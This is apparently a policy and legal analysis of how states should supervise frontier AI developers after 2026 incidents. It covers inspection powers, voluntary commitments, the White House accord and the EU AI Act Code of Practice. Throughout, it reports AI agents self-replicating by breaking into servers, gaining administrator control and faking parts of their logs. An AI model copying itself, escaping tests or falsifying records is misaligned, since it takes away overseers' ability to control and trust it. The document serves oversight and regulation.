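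GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. Australia's recommendation mentions its existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how the government may use information that companies share about cyber incidents. A good safe harbour would stop the regulator from basing a fine on a prompt and honest report, but would still let it inspect the company, order it to fix the fault and penalise what it found independently. A company that reported late or hid something would lose the protection.

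Aviation's other safeguard, anonymity, will work less well for AI companies. Aviation has thousands of pilots, but there are only about five frontier AI companies, so rivals could probably guess which one a report described. AI companies may therefore need firmer legal protection than pilots do.

Near-miss reports would be most useful to officials who can compare them. Each warning sign before the Hugging Face break-in seemed manageable to the people at OpenAI who dealt with it. An outsider who read about all of them in order might well have asked what the agents were doing.

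## Regulators' capacity to inspect and enforce

Incident reports achieve little unless officials can check and act on them. Article 5 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention requires states to take the legislative, administrative or other action their duties call for, including setting up "suitable monitoring mechanisms". The commentary says that a state must create and apply a regulatory framework, but need not involve itself in running a private company's activity.

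In the South China Sea arbitration of 2016, the Philippines complained that Chinese fishermen were taking giant clams, sea turtles and other endangered species. China had had a wildlife protection law since 1989, but the tribunal found no evidence that China had enforced it against these fishermen, and held that China had failed to exercise due diligence. China took no part in the case and rejects the ruling. A state with a good AI law but no working regulator would be open to the same criticism.

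### What supervising a developer takes

A supervisor needs staff who can read an agent's logs, repeat a replication test and tell whether a sandbox is sealed. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one official at a desk day and night takes about five people. Keeping two there takes about ten, and inspections would require more. The staff would also have to choose what to examine. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that AI companies are reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong.

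MacCarthy and Beier, like Toh, want oversight to begin before models are released. Inspectors would therefore need access to unreleased models, including versions with safeguards turned off, and to the original logs instead of the company's summary of them.

Secure facilities are harder to arrange. A regulator that keeps its own copy of a frontier model's weights creates a second place from which the weights could be stolen or the model could escape. Testing the model at the developer's site, on machines that officials control, would usually be safer. Even expert government testers can lose control of an agent, as the UK AI Security Institute did during its hacking challenge.

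The supervisor must also be able to demand documents, question employees and order a company to preserve evidence. Penalties have to be large enough to deter violations and deprive offenders of their gains, as the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said of sanctions for illegal fishing in a 2015 advisory opinion. If a developer spends $1 billion a year on computing for its agents, and monitoring them adds 20%, which is OpenAI's rough estimate, skipping the monitoring would save $200 million. A $1 million fine, the most California can impose for one violation, would do little to deter it.

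Finally, regulators must be able to act within hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant, where they can walk into the control room and see a problem. There are so few frontier AI companies that a government could afford a similar arrangement. The law could let the inspectors' agency suspend a test immediately and give the company a quick appeal afterwards.

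### Which regulators can give orders

The main public bodies differ more in their legal powers than in their size.

| Body | Size, with date | What it can do without the developer's consent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 71 people in its two enforcement units (July 2026) | Demand information, evaluate models, require changes or withdrawal from the EU market, and impose fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 150 staff (early 2025); about £66 million a year (2025) | Nothing, because it tests by agreement |
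| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (2024) | Nothing, because it tests by agreement |
| California's emergency services office and attorney general | No dedicated AI inspectorate under the 2025 law | Receive compulsory reports; the attorney general can sue for penalties |
| China's internet regulator and its provincial offices | 302 generative AI services on file at the end of 2024 | Inspect public services, demand explanations of data and algorithms, and order a suspension |

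The EU has the clearest powers over frontier developers. Under the AI Act, it can obtain documents (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report. Officials can also question company staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), and employees can report violations confidentially. The EU can fine a company just for withholding information or blocking an evaluation, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company therefore cannot safely stall until the evidence is out of date.

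The EU's AI Office has more than 140 employees, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, but not all of them enforce the rules. The European Commission lists units for robotics and innovation as well as the two that do enforcement. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, which has to cover biological weapons, hacking and manipulation as well as loss of control. Keeping two people on duty around the clock would take more than a quarter of that unit's staff.

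McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that 38 more staff are coming. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the figure at about 40, with the posts expected to open during 2027, so it would be unwise to count them yet. They would bring the two enforcement units to around 110 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The posts may also be hard to fill because the people the office needs can earn far more at the companies it supervises, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes.

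Before August 2026, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Three weeks is quick for a new regulator but far too slow to contain a copy that is already spreading. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it also remains unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

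Britain has almost the opposite problem, because its institute has the staff but cannot test a model if the developer refuses, or order a developer to stop. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in early 2025 that the institute had over 150 staff when the AI Office had about 85, only around 30 of them working on the AI Act. In September 2026, the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a statute to create a single, independent AI oversight body.

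The present arrangement is legally awkward for Britain because the institute is part of the government, so the state knows whatever the institute learns. If the institute found that a model was about to escape and the company ignored its advice, Britain would have to explain why it had not given anyone the power to intervene. The best solution is to let the institute's findings trigger orders from a regulator.

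In the United States, separate parts of the Commerce Department hold the expertise and the powers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, while another bureau controls exports. The department used that bureau's powers against Anthropic in June, but it has no general power to inspect a laboratory before an incident. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that American policymakers depend on voluntary disclosure to learn about the incident, and suggests questions for Congress to ask. Congress can compel answers by subpoena, but a congressional inquiry usually takes months.

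California's AI law relies on reports and fines and does not provide for laboratory inspections. New York has gone slightly further by creating an oversight office within its financial regulator. Chinese officials have broad powers to inspect and suspend AI services offered to the public and have long used these powers, but China does not appear to publish how many officials could assess whether a model can replicate.

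### What outside researchers saw at OpenAI

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows that outsiders can learn a lot when a company cooperates. Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They estimate that their records cover slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July, which makes the records good evidence of what the agents did.

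It is much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The researchers and the company had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. Most concerned the agents' behaviour and reasoning. The agreement left out what a regulator would most need to know: how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's response and planned repairs were adequate.

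The researchers' access also affected their findings. Their first visit was meant to last two days, and they initially worked from about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set. Jackson and Ford quote Greenblatt as writing that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the final visit. If the investigation had ended on schedule, its public account might have been seriously mistaken.

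Some of the evidence may have been unreliable. OpenAI saved the message board on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator control of the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages but could not rule this out. In more than 7% of the records, agents faked part of the log by making one command look like another, though every case the researchers found was small and easy to spot.

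OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material, using about $400,000 of free computing credits. Sol had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, so the investigators were relying on a model that was part of what they were investigating. They acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. At that price, the $10 million that Congress allowed for the American testing body in 2024 would cover the computing for 25 such investigations, with nothing left for other expenses.

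OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the researchers' private version had over 100. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text. It is more worrying that they admit to considering, while drafting, whether the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to consider this, because they would not need an invitation.

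A public investigator would have needed to cover the whole period from May, when agents first used a message board, until OpenAI shut down the last version of the responsible models on 29 July. It would have started by ordering OpenAI to preserve its logs, and would have questioned the staff who let the June test continue. It would also have needed access to the model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had sealed and encrypted that model, which was sensible for security but meant that only the company could unlock it. METR argues that investigators should be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigator should have used another company's model to read the logs.

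A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called for access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board can enter a crash site, examine records and issue subpoenas. It invites the manufacturer's engineers to help because they know the aircraft best, but it directs their work and writes its conclusions without them. It is also independent of the aviation regulator, so it can criticise the officials who approved the aircraft. An equally independent investigator of AI incidents could examine whether the government, as well as the company, had taken proper care.

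### How far a state can rely on auditors and company staff

People disagree about who should handle inspection and enforcement. Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) reports on a discussion among scholars at Harvard Law School's Rappaport Forum about how governments should respond to the Hugging Face attack. The lawyer Fiona Phillips told the International Bar Association that governments lack developers' technical expertise and knowledge of what happens inside models. That could be a reason to rely on private experts or for governments to hire more of their own. Jackson and Ford see pitfalls in government control, but note that nobody agrees on what third-party monitoring should look like.

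Aircraft certification is a useful precedent because governments have relied on company staff to help with it for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to check designs on its behalf. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 45 officials oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. During development, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software more powerful without key FAA engineers knowing. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

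Congress kept delegation afterwards because the FAA could not have replaced so many engineers. But its 2020 reform restricted what the agency could delegate on critical design features, gave the agency more say over which company employees could act for it, and protected those employees from interference by their managers.

An AI regulator could follow the same approach by letting company staff watch the monitors and check each sandbox, because these tasks are frequent and inspectors can repeat a sample of them. The regulator should itself decide whether to approve a training run, restart a suspended test or accept a new kind of safeguard. It should also test a new model's ability to replicate itself, because a company's old assumptions are most likely to fail there, as Boeing's did.

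Private auditors are more independent than employees, but there are few of them. Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the EU's staff. Many of them depend on the companies for access or contracts. Irregular, one of the best-known testing firms, was involved in several of the 2026 break-ins. A regulator should therefore choose the auditor itself, pay it from a levy on developers and receive its full report before the company can edit it.

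Delegation also carries a legal risk. Under the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, when the law empowers a private body to exercise public authority, the body's actions in that role count as the state's own conduct. If a government authorised company engineers to issue safety approvals in its name, a court might treat their careless approval as the government's. If a private auditor only gave advice, its work would probably not count as state conduct, but an official would then have to read the advice and decide.

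### When a court would find supervision inadequate

A court would probably consider what officials knew and whether they had the means to respond, and is unlikely to set a minimum number of inspectors. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living in the slum beside it. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger almost two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life, because officials knew of the risk and had not taken the necessary measures.

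A state with a frontier developer would probably fail this test if it had no one able to enter the laboratory, or if its regulator relied only on the company's own summaries. A state whose small regulator inspected regularly, challenged what it found and still missed a clever escape would have a good defence, since the duty is one of conduct. The EU could make that defence if its new staff arrive and use their powers, though *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the EU's pace and resources.

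The United States is in a weaker position because it can easily afford inspectors but no federal agency has a clear right to examine an unreleased model. If another model escaped and harmed people abroad, the government would have to explain why, after the warnings of 2026, it still depended on the companies to give its experts access.

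## Whether voluntary company commitments can be enough

The leading AI companies have promised to control their models, and some let outsiders check. If these promises are good enough, a government that depends on the companies' cooperation could argue that it has taken reasonable care without passing a law.

### The case for relying on promises

International law gives this argument some support, because a state can usually choose how to meet an obligation of conduct. Article 5 of the International Law Commission's articles on prevention refers to "legislative, administrative or other action", and an agreement with industry could count as "other action". In its 2011 deep-sea mining opinion, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea declined to prescribe particular measures because such policy choices belong to the state (paragraph 227).

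Companies also know their models better than officials do, and can change their promises faster than a legislature can change a statute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI took almost nine months to go from bill to signature. OpenAI and Anthropic described new safeguards within weeks after the break-ins came to light in July 2026. Both also reported slowing some training to improve safety, as Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026).

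Voluntary access has produced useful information too. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside those companies might start running without permission. METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In August, Anthropic was collecting test records to share with METR when it found a fourth break-in that its own search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the break-in happened in January, three months before the earliest case the company had reported. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Outside scrutiny helped without legal compulsion, but the break-in had already gone unnoticed for about seven months.

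Self-regulation has worked in at least one dangerous industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects and grades their plants. But those operators also need a licence, and a federal regulator can close their plants. By contrast, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no explicit sanctions in its early years, and a 2000 study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies.

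### The case that only law will do

The seabed chamber held that a state could not simply sign a contract with a mining company instead of legislating, because the Law of the Sea Convention expressly calls for laws, regulations and administrative measures (paragraph 223). Its other two reasons depend less on the treaty's wording. Outsiders could not invoke the contract against the state (paragraph 224), and they would struggle to verify that the state had met its obligations, since the contract might be secret (paragraph 225).

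A company's promise is weaker than a contract, because a government can at least sue over a broken contract. A published promise is more transparent than a secret contract, but outsiders still can't see whether the company keeps it.

The chamber's reliance on the treaty's wording does not carry over to AI, because no AI treaty has a similar clause. The chamber was also describing states that had chosen to sponsor a company on a seabed that the convention treats as the common heritage of mankind. Paragraph 239 is more useful because it describes making a company's obligations enforceable as "inherent" in the sponsoring state's due diligence, which suggests a principle that extends beyond one treaty. The full tribunal similarly held in its 2024 climate opinion that due diligence over marine pollution requires legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism. That opinion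 also concerns the law of the sea, but it covers private polluters that no state has sponsored.

Voluntary schemes are even less likely to satisfy human rights law. In its 2004 judgment on the Istanbul rubbish tip, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state's rules on dangerous activities "must make it compulsory for all those concerned to take practical measures" to protect people (paragraph 90). A company's commitment is not compulsory if the company may withdraw it.

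A state can breach its duties by leaving one important matter to companies, as a 2013 case against Norway shows. Divers who had worked for private firms in the North Sea oil industry suffered lasting injuries. Norway had safety rules and inspectors, but it let the firms keep their decompression tables confidential for commercial reasons. These tables set how quickly a diver could return to normal pressure. The European Court of Human Rights found that Norway had violated the divers' right to respect for private life because it had not made sure they received the information they needed to judge the risk.

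These judgments apply only to European states and mainly protect people within a state's own territory. But the United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires states to protect the right to life "by law". The US government has long denied that the covenant covers people abroad, so the covenant would help an American victim more than a foreign one.

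Competition is a practical reason to doubt voluntary commitments, because a company that stops to fix a problem may lose ground to one that does not. Druzin and colleagues note that industry leaders called for a six-month pause in AI development in March 2023, but no pause followed. A law that binds every competitor reduces this pressure, at least within one country.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

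In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, including self-replication, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* explains that the commitments were non-binding and covered only future models more powerful than those then available. Because American officials obtained a promise to test for self-replication, the government can't easily claim that the risk was unforeseeable in 2023.

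Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring sheet and gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%. The average for securing model weights, the commitment most relevant to replication, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

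The study measured disclosure, so a company that protected its weights well but disclosed little about it would have scored badly, even though some secrecy about security is sensible. A high score doesn't prove that a company is safe either. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and its agents broke into Hugging Face the following year.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. The second promise was potentially very strong, but each company decided for itself which risks were too great and what counted as sufficient.

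By late 2025, 12 of the about 20 companies that had signed had published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed all 12 using 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35% and measured the quality of the written plans, not whether companies followed them.

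A company and its critics may disagree about whether it has broken a voluntary commitment. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaching the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google maintained that it was honouring its commitments, and no authority was responsible for settling the dispute.

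Companies can also loosen a promise without breaking it. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework treated model autonomy, including the ability to replicate, as one of four risks that could trigger restrictions. In April 2025, the company moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics that do not trigger restrictions. The new version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may have had good technical reasons for the first change, but it weakened the company's promise on replication a year before the experiments by Air and colleagues.

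### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

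Companies are to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company that managed this would stop its models from seizing other people's servers to copy themselves. But a model could still rent a server with a stolen identity, and none of the four layers specifically covers copied weights or shutting down escaped copies. The reports go to the company's own board, not to a public authority.

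The list of signatories also has gaps. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out large amounts of computing power, did not sign. Neither did Alibaba, whose open-weight models copied themselves in the experiments by Air and colleagues.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the government cannot fine a company for ignoring it. According to the text, laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

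The accord is inexpensive and flexible, and it would probably improve safety if every signatory carried it out. But it does not meet the requirements that a measure be binding and enforced by the state. It might also weaken the American government's legal position, because it shows that officials knew models were hacking systems in unintended ways and chose a response that no one can enforce.

### What outside reviewers can confirm

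The accord relies heavily on outside evaluators, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show some of what they can do. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

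The July finding should reassure a government only briefly. If the risk is low because models lack certain abilities, it may not stay low for long, and a regulator could not rely on the finding for the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight because they saw only Anthropic's internal report. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

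Access has improved since then. From 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and gave up any veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). In November, after a separate study with extensive access, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time about AI automating AI research. But it thought it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). If METR is right, Anthropic missed the point at which its own policy called for more caution.

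The public could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the information could help other AI developers go faster. That is a sensible reason to keep it from the public, but not from a regulator, and it resembles the commercial secrecy that Norway wrongly tolerated over the diving tables.

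Even with better access, inspectors may be unable to assess some risks. Cotra argues that discussion of verifying and auditing companies is ahead of the science, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Inspectors with legal powers would face this problem as much as invited ones, but they could at least verify simpler facts, such as whether a company isolates its tests and who can copy the weights.

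### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press.

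The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

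Outsiders cannot tell from this which account is right. A company may legitimately punish staff who mishandle secrets, even if they meant well. But under a voluntary system, OpenAI both decides what its employees may tell an evaluator and judges whether they went too far. Other employees may now say less than the rules allow, to be safe.

A statute could specify in advance which disclosures are protected. California's 2025 law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients, so a law that relied on them would also need to protect honest disclosures to them.

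These protections matter because a company's leaders may not act on a warning. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI's leadership had dismissed internal warnings months before the first break-ins.

### Promises with legal force

A government can let companies write much of the content of the rules and then give those rules legal force, which is a middle option between relying on a bare promise and imposing detailed regulation.

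| Form | Who can change it | What happens if the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge, such as the White House accord | The company | Bad publicity |
| Contract with the government | Both parties together | The government can sue |
| Company plan that a statute makes binding | The company, within limits the statute sets | A public authority can seek penalties |
| Code that a public body has approved | The public body | The company has to show that it met the law in another way |
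| Formal order based on the company's promises | The authority or a court | Heavy penalties |

California's law requires large frontier developers to follow their own published plans and bans materially false statements about compliance. A company can still rewrite its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This lets companies change their plans as quickly as they could change a voluntary promise, but it also lets them legally weaken those plans. The law could prevent that by setting minimum standards for the most important safeguards, such as isolated testing and secure model weights.

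British workplace safety law gives companies more certainty. An employer need not follow an approved code of practice, but if prosecutors show that it ignored a relevant part, the employer must prove that it complied with the law some other way. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that invented a better sandbox could use it without waiting for a new regulation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly offers signatories a simpler way to show compliance.

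A formal order can turn a broken promise into an enforceable duty. In 2011, Facebook settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. It paid no fine, but the settlement placed it under a binding order. When the Commission later accused it of violating that order, Facebook paid $5 billion. After an AI escapes, a regulator could similarly put the company's promised repairs into an order with deadlines.

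Voluntary government testing is a weaker compromise. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land (2026). The review gives officials more information than a public pledge, but developers can refuse it. Like other checks tied to release, it also does not cover earlier tests. It would satisfy the duty to prevent much better if officials could compel companies that declined to take part.

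### How long a government can rely on promises

Relying on voluntary commitments was easier to defend before July 2026, when replication had been seen mostly in laboratories. It can still be reasonable for models that pose little risk, for safeguards too new to write into law, and as a temporary measure while the legislature works on a law. In each case, the government should have some way to find out whether companies keep their commitments.

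A government needs time to investigate and legislate after a known failure, but that time is limited. In the Istanbul case, the European Court of Human Rights did not excuse almost two years of inaction. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took ten weeks to pass a law moving passenger screening from the airlines to a federal agency. This shows how quickly a legislature can act, but few AI incidents would create that much agreement, so it is better not to treat ten weeks as a deadline.

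No court has set a timetable for AI, but a reasonable one might allow days to demand information and preserve logs, weeks to obtain written undertakings that give inspectors access, and about a year to pass a law. A government that already has suitable powers has less excuse for waiting. Governments also have less time if lives are at risk or the company has already broken a similar promise.

On that timetable, the United States could still defend the accord as a stopgap in December 2026, provided officials are checking what the companies do and Congress is seriously considering legislation. By the second half of 2027, that defence would be very weak. Another escape of the same kind could end it sooner, because the government would then be relying on a promise it knew had failed.

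## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice as a benchmark

The European Union has given legal force to some of the AI companies' safety promises. Its AI Act binds companies that sell the most advanced models in Europe, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. A court judging another government's AI rules might well compare them with the EU's.

### Which models the Act covers

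The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply only to those that pose systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Commission can also add a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, as RGPD's *Article 51* sets out.

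The Act presumes that a model above its 10²⁵ threshold has such capabilities. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model is safe despite its size. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission can revise the criteria as technology develops, without a new Act.

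The Commission's power to add smaller models matters for replication because Qwen3.6-27B would probably fall below the threshold. But a small model can be good at copying itself and mediocre at most other things, so the Commission might struggle to show that such a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. The Act's criteria for adding a model include its autonomy and number of users, but not its ability to replicate.

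### From four duties to a working procedure

Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider must assess risks from the model's development as well as from its sale and use.

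These duties don't specify what an engineer should do about a model that might copy its own weights. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025 after a process involving nearly 1,000 participants, is much more specific. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives have confirmed that companies can use it to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

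The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and includes "self-replication" among the possible causes. Its list of dangerous abilities also includes "capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment". Signatories must therefore cover replication in their assessments.

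The company first writes a framework for managing these risks and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. It then develops scenarios for each risk. For replication, one scenario might be that a model breaks into a rented server during a hacking test and installs itself there.

Next, the company must test the model using state-of-the-art methods and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Testers should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. This would make a large difference for a model like GPT-5.4, which often refused to replicate. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most tests.

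The company compares the results with risk tiers, which are measurable levels of ability that it sets itself. At least one tier must be above what the model can do. A company might set a tier at the point where a model makes working copies of itself in half of its attempts on a standard set of vulnerable servers. It must say what safeguards it would need at that tier, estimate when its models will reach it and leave a safety margin for errors in the tests. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, if necessary, withhold or withdraw the model.

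The Code sets a separate target for security. The company must plan for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, a standard that closely resembles the third of RAND's five security levels. It must also plan for insider threats, which the Code defines to include AI models that copy out their own weights.

The required measures include a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and sandboxes around models. Companies must also make it harder to extract weights through any software that can access them, for example by limiting how fast it can send data. At one megabyte a second, extracting a 54-gigabyte model like Qwen3.6-27B would take 15 hours, which gives a security team time to notice. A company can use other measures if they achieve the same aims.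 The security commitment does not apply to a model if anyone can download a more capable one, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a safety report on the model. The report explains why the risk is acceptable and what could change that judgement. It also describes how the company uses the model internally and includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. For its most capable models on the market, the company normally updates the report every six months. In some cases it can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late.

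Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one that has already passed or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could become common because few evaluators are qualified to test frontier models. A company that uses that exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the Code since July 2025, so the text predates the break-ins of 2026. It has proposed amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, after consultations in 2025 revealed what it calls implementation challenges. The proposal mainly concerned matters such as the timetable for high-risk systems and does not appear to have changed the main duties in Article 55.

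### Who signed, and what happens to those who did not

As of August 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, are not on the list either.

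A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55, and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. A company like Meta can therefore choose different safeguards, but it has to do more work to show that they are good enough.

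Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This later deadline applies to Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025.

### The AI Office's first test

The AI Office has had the power to inspect models, order changes and fine companies since 2 August 2026. The Commission can also accept a company's offer to reduce a systemic risk and quickly make that offer legally binding. According to Mätzler, the office has set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

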